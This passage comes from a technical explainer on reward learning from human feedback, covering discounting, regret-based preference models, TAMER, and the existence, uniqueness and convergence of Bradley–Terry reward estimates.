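for some positive $k$. With $k=1$, the weight halves between steps 0 and 1 but falls by only a tenth or so later on: Moghimi and colleagues calculate that the weight at step 10 is 10/11 of the weight at step 9. People who discount like this can reverse their preferences. Offered 1 dollar today or 1.10 tomorrow, they take the dollar, but when both dates are a year away they wait the extra day.

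Using hyperbolic weights in the likelihood only requires replacing $\gamma^t$ with $d(t)$. In the example with clips A and B, $k=1$ gives returns of 1 and 2, so raters would choose A 27% of the time. An exponential model with $\gamma=0.58$ predicts the same for this pair. The two models differ on longer clips. At the tenth step, the hyperbolic weight is 0.1 and the exponential weight is 0.007. Short clips therefore won't show which kind of discounting the raters use.

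The reversals can lead a person to abandon a plan partway through. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so buying and exercising is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the same person now prefers to go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such a change of mind.

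This means that a clip's starting point matters for reward learning. Suppose one clip shows somebody buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits, and another shows somebody buying it and going home. The returns are 1 and −1, so a hyperbolic rater prefers the first clip 88% of the time. If the analyst cuts the purchase from both clips, the returns become −1 and 0, and the same rater prefers the first clip only 27% of the time. Under exponential discounting, cutting a shared first step can change the strength of a preference but not its direction, so if majority preferences reverse when that step is cut, that is evidence against any fixed $\gamma$.

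Skalse and Abate prove that watching somebody who doesn't discount exponentially may not reveal enough about the reward to determine the best policy, even with unlimited data and a known discount function. Their theorems concern demonstrations, where the observer sees only the person's actions, and do not carry over directly to evaluations. If $k$ is known and raters score whole sequences, the scores are still weighted sums of step rewards, and the same regression as before can recover the rewards from sufficiently varied sequences.

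The question of which policy to train does carry over. Even after learning the rewards for the gym example exactly, a designer could train a generator either to follow the plan that looked best at the start or to reconsider at every step and go home. Moghimi and colleagues use a plan's value as judged at the start as the objective, and show that the best policy must then depend on how much time has passed. On Atari games, their time-dependent policies scored better than an earlier method that ignored this dependence. The designer could also drop the discount and add up the rewards, which makes exercising worth 14 after the purchase and removes the conflict. That would treat the rater's impatience as a habit to correct, and the designer cannot tell from the evaluations whether the rater would agree.

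Experiments on discounting also ask people to choose between rewards they must wait for, but someone rating a finished conversation isn't waiting for anything and may well remember the end better than the beginning. A value of $k$ taken from experiments with money could then give earlier steps more weight when the rater gives later steps more, so it is safer to estimate the weights from the ratings.

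## What raters respond to

Discounting changes how much each step reward counts, but the return still includes only what happened inside the sequence, while people often also consider what is likely to happen next. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car swerving away from a wall with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that the return is often the wrong quantity to put into the evaluation model.

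### Three quantities a rater could judge

The alternatives use two more terms from reinforcement learning. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards if the agent always chooses the best action. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same sum if the agent takes action $a$ first and the best actions after that. The advantage of the action is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

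For a clip of $T$ steps that ends in state $s_T$, the three models use these scores:

| What the rater judges | Score of the clip |
|---|---|
| Accumulated reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Accumulated reward plus expected future | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ |

Accumulated reward is the undiscounted return. Regret is the total amount by which the choices fell short of the best available ones. In the last row, $V(s_T)$ is the reward the rater expects to follow from the final state, which may be wrong. All three models pass the difference between two clips' scores through the same logistic function as before.

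In an example task, a robot walks along a corridor of squares with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal, so the optimal value of a square is minus its distance from the goal. In clip A, the robot starts eight squares from the goal and walks two squares towards it. In clip B, it starts three squares away, steps back one square and then returns.

| Model | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A |
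|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated reward | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Regret, sign reversed | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Accumulated reward plus expected future | −8 | −5 | 0.05 |

Both clips have the same accumulated reward, so raters who judge by that measure would be indifferent between them. Raters who judge by regret would prefer the robot that made no mistakes, and those who judge by expected future reward would prefer the robot that ends up closer to the goal.

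If every action always has the same result, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the values of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0).$$

Regret therefore differs from the third model only in the value of the starting state, provided the rater's expectations are correct. When two clips start in the same state, both models predict the same preference between them. If both clips also run to the end of the task, no future reward remains and all three models agree.

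### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues (online 2022, journal 2024) compared how well accumulated reward and regret explain people's choices. Their task used a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Online workers learned these amounts as dollar values, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, 1,812 choices by 50 people remained.

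Since the participants had learned the true reward, the researchers could calculate both scores for every clip and had to fit only the scores' scale. On held-out choices, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for accumulated reward and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice a person actually made. Regret fits better than accumulated reward, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

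A second analysis didn't depend on the logistic formula. Among pairs with the same difference in accumulated reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People evidently considered where the van started and ended, not only the reward accumulated along the way.

Learning a reward under the regret model is harder because $V^*$ depends on the reward, so the software would have to find the best policy again each time training changes $\theta$. Knox and colleagues avoid this with a linear reward and a fixed set of policies. For each policy $\pi$, they calculate in advance the expected feature totals $\psi^\pi(s)$ from every state. The value of that policy under any $\theta$ is then $\theta\cdot\psi^\pi(s)$, and the highest value in the set approximates $V^*(s)$.

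They split the human choices into training sets of different sizes. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. On 100 randomly generated grids, where a program made choices according to whichever model was being fitted, the regret model did better at every dataset size.

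In the human test, the researchers helped the accumulated-reward model by collecting a second round of comparisons solely to improve it. Without those comparisons, its learned rewards led to worse driving than random moves. But the test also made regret easier to judge, because the game has only six reward features and the participants had just learned what everything was worth. Raters who don't know the best action can't judge regret accurately.

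### What perfect data would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that if raters judge clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length determine the optimal policies. Clips with zero regret rank highest, and these are exactly the clips made up of optimal actions, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in every state.

Accumulated reward has no such guarantee. Besides the problems with single-step clips and added constants discussed earlier with discounting, it can fail even when raters make no errors. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and otherwise loses 10. Gambling is better on average if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free rater prefers a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, so the comparisons are identical.

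Noisy choices could reveal the size of the prize, but only with a very large dataset. Under the logistic model, a rater would prefer playing safe to a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. If the rater responds to regret instead, the two prizes are immediately distinguishable, because the rater prefers every clip of the gamble to every clip of playing safe if the prize is 11, and the reverse if it is 9.

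This requires a rater who prefers a sensible gamble that lost 10 to no gamble. Some people would surely judge the outcome instead. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Most software models raters as judging accumulated reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out what such software learns if raters judge regret instead. The reward and regret models both sum a function of state and action over the steps of a clip, and fitting either model finds the function that best explains the raters' choices. If raters judge regret, that function is the advantage $A^*$, even though it is labeled a reward in the software.

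Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any discount factor. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can collect a total above zero, and a policy reaches zero by always taking the best action. In the corridor, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so an agent doesn't need to look ahead to see which is better. In simulations, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward.

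The trouble arises because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. A fit could just as well assign 1.2 to a step towards the goal and −0.8 to a step away. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum would then pace back and forth forever, because each round trip earns 0.4. If the constant is far enough below zero, the agent may instead accept a bad ending to stop the losses. In 1,080 simulated runs, the sign of the best possible loop's total reward largely predicted such failures.

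One remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each extra step, which determines the constant. On 30 random grids, this greatly improved the results of using the advantage as a reward but didn't completely remove the problem. A simpler remedy is to use the learned function as an advantage and always take the action with the highest value. This requires no reinforcement learning, and an added constant can't change which action has the highest value. All the choices in these tests came from a program that followed the regret model, so the tests don't show what happens when people mix several ways of judging.

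### Separating goals from beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider raters who are wrong about how the environment works. Suppose a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid, and believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. This rater prefers one step towards the left edge to two steps towards the treasure. If we fit the regret model to this preference using the true grid, which does not wrap around, we will infer a large reward on the left.

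Their alternative is the third model in the table, with both $r$ and $V$ learned by maximum likelihood:

$$P(A\succ B)=g\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s^A_t,a^A_t)+V_\theta(s^A_T)-\sum_t r_\theta(s^B_t,a^B_t)-V_\theta(s^B_T)\Big).$$

The data can separate the two functions because a state's value counts only when a clip ends there, while a step's reward counts wherever the step occurs. If the rater likes clips that end at the left edge but not clips that touch the edge and come back, the fit gives the edge a high value and no reward. The agent can then keep $r$, which represents the rater's goal, and discard $V$, which contains the mistaken belief.

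Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes the rater's preferences over complete, infinitely long futures. The second is that the rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed set of beliefs about the environment and the agent's behaviour, under which the starting point has no lasting effect. Then some pair of $r$ and $V$ explains the rater's choices, and in every such pair $r$ ranks complete futures as the rater would, even if the rater's beliefs about the environment and the agent are completely wrong.

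They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, using two simulated raters who had the same goal but differed in that one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The fit recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lot for such a small grid. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards. Showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state helped, because the two values of $V$ then cancel.

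The model is a fairly safe choice if raters judge accumulated reward, since the fit can set $V$ to zero. It does not help if raters judge regret and have false beliefs, because their mistake then affects every step and none of the three models recovers the goal.

A reward model that ignores the future a rater expects can rank the rewards of two actions in the wrong order. Marklund and Van Roy describe one action that earns 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, and another that earns 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The rater scores them 1 and −0.5, so an accumulated-reward model learns that the first action has the higher reward.

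This doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. If transitions are deterministic and both clips start in the same state, a per-step reward of $r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ explains the choices perfectly. Over a complete task, the added values cancel except at the start and the end. The best policy therefore stays the same, as long as the rater expects no further reward after the task ends and the data determine the constant. A designer who lacks the resources to learn $V$ can reduce the risk by always comparing clips that start in the same state.

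### Changing the raters instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again to test three ways of making people's choices fit the preference model. The first displayed each clip's accumulated reward or regret next to it. This requires the true reward, so it only shows what is possible. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with one asking which path had better immediate outcomes or one asking which path reflected better decision-making.

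The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the clip with the better score under the target model, first without and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | Target: accumulated reward | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Score on display | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Different question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

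All six increases are statistically significant, and the two small decreases are not. Without any intervention, regret predicted people's choices better than accumulated reward in all four experiments, which supports the earlier study. That also left the interventions less room to move choices towards regret. In the new game, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on accumulated reward, and they rated themselves worse at the calculation.

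Many people trained to judge by accumulated reward don't believe in the rule they are taught. In the first game, people rated how often they agreed with their rule on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, and those trained on accumulated reward averaged 4.2. The accumulated-reward group still followed its rule, but the rewards learned from its choices were poor. The likely reason is again the unknown constant, because randomly generated clips rarely showed one van finishing earlier than another. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with that difference improved the results.

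In most of the other cases, the interventions led to better learned rewards, but the groups were small, with about 40 people per condition for the displays and 9 or 10 for the rest. In the experiment with different questions, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants, mainly for not understanding the game. In another version of the game, with tunnels that lead to random places, neither question brought choices significantly closer to its target model.

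Changing the question takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even for a gain of ten points. A developer should still check on a few known cases that the new wording has the intended effect. In the game with tunnels, for example, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up instead made people's choices fit regret better.

### Single ratings and language

All these experiments used comparisons of clips from simple games. Marklund and Van Roy only suggest that their model could apply to ratings of single outputs. They mention earlier work by Gong and Zhang that treats a rating as the distance from what the rater believes to be optimal.

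The difference could matter for the appointment system. With the invented rewards from the beginning, a successful conversation of eight turns without rejections has a return of 6. Suppose two users have such conversations, but the first user's calendar would have allowed an appointment after three turns, with a return of 8.5, while the second user's calendar needed all eight. The returns are equal, but the first conversation has a regret of 2.5 and the second has none. Users who judge regret, and know what was possible, would rate the second higher. If long conversations mostly come from difficult calendars, a regression that ignores this will underestimate how much users dislike extra turns.

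For language, the main result is a reinterpretation of the scores used to train chatbots. Raters usually compare single replies, and developers then train the chatbot to get the highest score for its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues call this an arbitrary choice if the scores are rewards, because later turns count too. If the scores are advantages, it makes sense, because an advantage already includes the effect on later turns. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its success which interpretation is right. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, the claim that annotators judge regret is still a hypothesis.

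When raters compare complete answers to one prompt, it may not matter which of the three models describes them, because both answers start from the same state and all three models agree if nothing follows. The models differ when the conversation continues. A reply that asks a clarifying question provides nothing useful yet, so a rater who judges accumulated reward would prefer a reasonable guess, while a rater who thinks ahead might prefer the clarifying question. An experimenter could test this by telling half the raters that the conversation ends after the reply and the other half that it continues.

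### Signals during the sequence

Some trainers give feedback while the agent is still acting, for instance by pressing one button for good behaviour and another for bad. Each signal arrives late, because people need time to judge what they saw and react. If the agent takes several steps a second, the trainer is probably responding to an earlier step.

Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method for this called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They wanted people who know a task to be able to teach it without any knowledge of programming. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's signal from the state and the action, and divides each signal among recent steps according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to them. If $f$ is the probability density of the delay, a step that lasted from time $a_t$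 to $b_t$ gets the following share of a signal at time $h$:

$$w_t=\int_{h-b_t}^{h-a_t} f(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose delays are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. The step just before the signal gets zero weight, and the three steps before that get a weight of one third each. If the signal is the weighted sum of the three steps' predicted values plus Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is again least squares, with the weights $w_t$ in place of $\gamma^t$. The method does not help with a text that people read only after it is finished, because the time of the rating can't be used to tell which words it refers to.

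Knox, Stone and Breazeal explain that TAMER treats a signal as a full judgement of recent behaviour because trainers already consider long-term effects when they give it. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest predicted signal and does not plan ahead, which amounts to setting $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ to zero. The same argument applies to advantages.

Adding up the signals over time can teach an agent behavior the trainer never wanted, because people tend to give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the result "positive circuits". Suppose a trainer gives 0.2 on average for every reasonable step and 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that reaches the goal on its fifth step collects 1.8. One that walks in circles forever collects 20 at $\gamma_{\text{opt}}=0.99$, so the agent learns to avoid the goal.

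## When the estimate exists, is unique and is accurate

Maximum likelihood can fail to produce a usable reward even when the evaluation model describes the raters correctly. The likelihood may have no maximum, or it may reach its maximum at many parameter values. Even a unique estimate can be inaccurate where there is little data.

### When the likelihood has no maximum

Suppose raters prefer conversation A to conversation B in all ten comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood is $g(\Delta)^{10}$, where $g$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. The likelihood is 0.62 at $\Delta = 3$, 0.94 at $\Delta = 5$ and 0.9995 at $\Delta = 10$. It keeps rising as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches 1, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Software will still return a number, but its value depends on when the algorithm stopped.

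Ford found the general condition in 1957, for the case where every sequence has a separate return. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from one sequence to another if raters preferred the first at least once. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the theorem, once a constraint fixes the zero of the scale, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from every sequence to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it isn't enough for comparisons to link all the sequences.

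| Results | Do comparisons link all sequences? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C | yes | none, both leads grow without limit |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | yes | all three equal |
| A and B win once each, C and D win once each | no | finite, but the gap between the two pairs is arbitrary |

More comparisons of the same pairs make a finite estimate likelier. Suppose there are $n$ sequences, comparisons link them all, and raters judge every compared pair at least $L$ times. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that a finite estimate then exists with probability at least

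$$1-n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between two strengths. With ten sequences, a ratio of 4 and 40 comparisons per pair, this is 98.8%. In typical data for language models, raters compare each pair of responses once, so separate returns for each response would never have a finite estimate.

A reward function shared by all sequences can help, because a comparison of one pair then also limits the leads in others. For a linear reward there is still no finite estimate if some direction $w$ satisfies

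$$w\cdot\big(\mu(\tau_c)-\mu(\tau_r)\big)\ge 0$$

for every chosen sequence $\tau_c$ and rejected sequence $\tau_r$, with a strict inequality at least once. Moving $\theta$ along $w$ then raises the likelihood forever. If users of the appointment system preferred the shorter conversation in every comparison, for example, the estimated deduction per turn would have no limit. This is the condition for logistic regression, for which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites work by Albert and Anderson from 1984. A large neural network can order almost any training set correctly, so it will usually have such directions.

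Allowing for careless raters doesn't prevent infinite estimates, and it can produce them where the plain model's estimate is finite. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps the probability of any choice at 0.95. If A wins 39 of 40 comparisons, the plain model's estimate of A's reward lead is ln 39, or about 3.7. The model with random answers can't reach the observed 97.5%, so its likelihood keeps rising as the lead grows, and no finite estimate exists.

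Learned thresholds can grow too. Suppose some choice of returns and thresholds places every difference in returns inside the interval for its observed grade. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that multiplying all returns and thresholds by the same factor above 1 then raises the likelihood. As the factor grows, the probability of every observed grade approaches 1. For example, if a grade's interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the model predicts a difference of 1, the grade has a probability of 0.24. Doubling the scale raises that probability to 0.46, and increasing the scale tenfold raises it to 0.99.

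This result depends on every training example being in the right interval. Suppose a second comparison got the same grade, but its predicted difference is 2, which is outside the interval. On the tenfold scale, its grade has a probability of only 0.007, and the joint probability of the two grades is highest at a factor between 2 and 3. Inconsistent ratings therefore keep the scale finite as long as the model is too simple to fit them.

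### Keeping the estimate finite

The usual remedy is a penalty on large parameters, which has the same effect as a prior distribution centred on zero. With a Gaussian prior on A's lead, the objective for ten wins out of ten becomes

$$10\log g(\Delta)-\frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2},$$

where $s$ is the prior's standard deviation. The best lead is 1.6 for $s=1$ and 2.6 for $s=2$, so A's predicted chance of winning is 84% or 93%. The data rule out neither value, and the analyst's choice of $s$ decides between them. Its influence fades only slowly as one-sided evidence accumulates: a hundred wins out of a hundred give a lead of 4.5 for $s=2$.

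Afsharrad and colleagues penalise the squares of the thresholds and say that this ensures a finite solution. This claim is slightly too strong, because for a pair with the highest grade, the probability of that grade keeps rising as the difference in returns moves past the last threshold, even if the thresholds stay fixed. A flexible model can therefore increase such differences without limit, although the gain in likelihood soon becomes tiny. Penalising the reward parameters as well would ensure a finite solution.

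The penalty can pull the weights towards values other than zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles of small networks that share one language model. Training penalises each network for moving away from its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons provide little information about the reward, the networks stay near their different starting points, and the resulting differences in their predictions indicate that the reward is uncertain.

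Early stopping works without a penalty term. In the example with ten wins, the gradient is proportional to $1-g(\Delta)$ and shrinks as the lead grows, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the lead. A developer can stop when the likelihood of held-out evaluations no longer rises. Reward models are commonly trained for a single pass over the comparisons, which is a crude form of early stopping. A single pass is not always best. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, reports the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these models were trained for two passes.

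### What comparisons leave free

A finite estimate may still be one of many. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward maximising the likelihood of comparisons is generally not unique, and that fixing the reward of one reference action makes it unique. Setting the average return to zero works equally well, as does fixing any other weighted sum of the returns whose weights don't add up to zero. If the weights do add up to zero, fixing the sum doesn't make the estimate unique, because the sum stays the same when every return rises by the same amount.

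Comparing a language model's responses only with others to the same prompt leaves a free constant for each prompt, so 10,000 prompts need 10,000 references. In practice, the reward network's architecture and starting weights determine these constants, since the network can't easily shift its scores for one prompt without affecting those for similar prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

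The ensembles in *RewardUQ* use a second penalty, on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. It pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero without changing the predicted choices. But this average is only a convention. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would both average zero, so the penalty adds no information about which prompt got the better answers.

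### Recovering step rewards

An evaluation of a whole sequence can at most determine its return. Suppose a confirmation has reward $a$, a proposal has reward $b$, and we know the returns of two conversations exactly. The first has two confirmations, one proposal and a return of 7. The second has four confirmations, two proposals and a return of 14. Both $a=3$, $b=1$ and $a=1$, $b=5$ fit these returns, because the second conversation has exactly twice as many of each step as the first. If the second conversation instead has one confirmation, two proposals and a return of 5, only $a=3$, $b=1$ fits.

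The general condition concerns the matrix $M$ that has one row of feature totals for each rated sequence:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has rank 1},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has rank 2}.$$

With $d$ features, known returns determine the step rewards if and only if $M$ has rank $d$. Otherwise, some nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $Mu=0$, so $\theta$ and $\theta+u$ give every rated sequence the same return.

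For comparisons, each row is the difference between two sequences' totals. Comparing the last two conversations gives the single row $(1,-1)$, so it determines only that $a-b=2$. If all conversations have the same length and every step has exactly one type, each row sums to zero. The rank is then at most $d-1$, so such comparisons can't determine the constant in the step rewards.

The condition is very hard to meet for text. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of 100-token responses. Each token appears in its own context, so there could be two million different step rewards to estimate from only 10,000 rows. A model that puts the whole return on the last token can fit the comparisons exactly as well as one that divides it sensibly among the tokens. Any division of the return comes from the design of the reward model, such as features that many contexts share.

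A test of whole sequences won't reveal the problem, so step rewards need their own test if anyone intends to use them individually. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning several objectives from preferences, gives an example from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. One method ranked complete behaviours better than its competitor did, but its estimated rewards correlated much less well with the true reward at individual states. The study doesn't establish that missing rank caused this.

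### Labels for individual steps

A label for a single step adds a row to $M$ for that step alone. If a rater reports that a confirmation is worth 3, the first conversation's return of 7 is enough to give $b=1$. When labels and whole-sequence evaluations depend on the same parameters, and are independent given those parameters, their log-likelihoods add:

$$\sum_i\log p\big(e_i\mid R_\theta(\tau_i)\big)+\sum_{(i,t)\ \text{labelled}}\log p\big(\ell_{i,t}\mid r_\theta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big),$$

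where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the label for step $t$ of sequence $i$. The designer doesn't have to label everything, only enough steps to supply the missing directions.

The 1,656 video calls that Lee and colleagues used averaged 159 turns, so labelling every turn would take about 263,000 human judgements. In the worst case that Ren and Xie analysed, a reward for each of the $H$ steps makes the number of sequences needed grow like $H^3$ instead of $H^4$. But each sequence then needs $H$ labels, so the number of judgements still grows like $H^4$. In that case, step labels help most when sequences are hard to generate, as with a physical robot.

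The labels must also measure step rewards. Marking a reasoning step as correct doesn't measure how much it contributed to the answer, and judging a chatbot's turn by how it will affect the rest of the conversation measures something closer to an advantage than a reward. Adding such labels to the likelihood as if they were step rewards would make the estimate unique but wrong.

### How fast a linear reward converges

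Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. Let $x_i$ be the difference in feature totals in the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons, and let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. They assume that the true parameter vector $\theta^*$ is no longer than a known limit $B$, and search only among such vectors, which also keeps the estimate finite. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

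$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\|u\|_A=\sqrt{u^\top Au}$ and $C$ is a constant.

Apart from the small term with $\lambda$, the square of the left side of the formula is the average squared error in the predicted differences between the sequences that raters compared. The estimate therefore becomes accurate for differences like those in the data. However, $\theta$ can be very wrong in directions that the comparisons rarely cover, because errors there add little to this average.

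The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all permitted differences in returns. If returns can differ by as much as $D$, then $\gamma=1/(2+e^{D}+e^{-D})$, which is 0.105 for $D=2$ and 0.000045 for $D=10$. The second case needs about five million times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, because raters almost always agree when one sequence is far better, and their choices don't show how much better it is. Since the possible difference grows with the number of steps, the guarantee weakens exponentially with length. But this is a worst-case bound, and long sequences with similar returns can still be informative.

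Zhu and colleagues also find that maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood and splitting each ranking into pairs both converge to the true parameters, but the first method has a smaller error with enough data. In simulations, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. All the simulated rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model itself, so the result only shows that the first method is more efficient when that model is correct.

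### A good fit and a bad choice

A small error on the compared pairs doesn't ensure that the output with the highest estimated reward is a good one. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four possible outputs. The true parameters are −1 and 0.1, leaving out the parameter for a feature that is zero for all four outputs.

| Output | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 |
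| B | 1, 0 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C only once. The comparisons of A with B determine the second parameter, but only the comparison of B with C provides evidence about the first. The rater prefers B in that comparison with probability 0.27. If so, the estimate of the first parameter is positive, so A seems better than D, and B seems better than C. Choosing the output with the highest estimated reward then gives A or B, which loses at least 1 compared with D. More comparisons of A with B do not reduce this risk, and Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

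This is consistent with the convergence result. An error of 2 in the first parameter adds only $4/n$ to the average squared error, because one comparison in $n$ depends on it. But maximising the estimate over all outputs can select one whose estimate is high by accident.

A pessimistic estimate subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. Let $f$ be the right-hand side of the convergence bound, and $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average features of the outputs that policy $\pi$ produces. The lowest value of the policy that is still compatible with the data is

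$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\cdot\hat\theta-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|,$$

where $v$ holds the features of a reference output. In the example with $n=1{,}000$, output C as the reference and a negligible $\lambda$, the factor that multiplies $f$ is about 32 for A and B, and 1 for D. It grows like $\sqrt n$ for A and B while $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so their deduction stays the same size and D's disappears. Pessimism thus gives up the accidental advantage of A and B. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

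The reference $v$ is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose raters compare only two outputs, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature always cancels, so the uncertainty about either output, measured from zero, grows without bound as $\lambda$ shrinks. If $v$ is the second output's feature vector, the uncertainty about the first output is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

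The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the data to cover the best policy's features well, but not every possible output. If the data contain almost no information about the best outputs, the pessimistic policy will avoid them too. Simulations of the four-output example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, agreed with the theory. With more comparisons, the estimate became more accurate on the compared pairs, but only the pessimistic version led to steadily better choices.

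### Neural reward models with sparse comparisons

For rewards that aren't linear, part of Zhu and colleagues' bound doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a bound that does shrink, for networks whose input is an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers describing each prompt and response. They start from the scarcity of comparisons in reward learning. A public arena used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 language models, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward learning, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least about $N\log N$.

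The network escapes this limit by assuming that similar embeddings have similar rewards. The error in its predicted choice probabilities, measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence with a cap on extreme values, falls like

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

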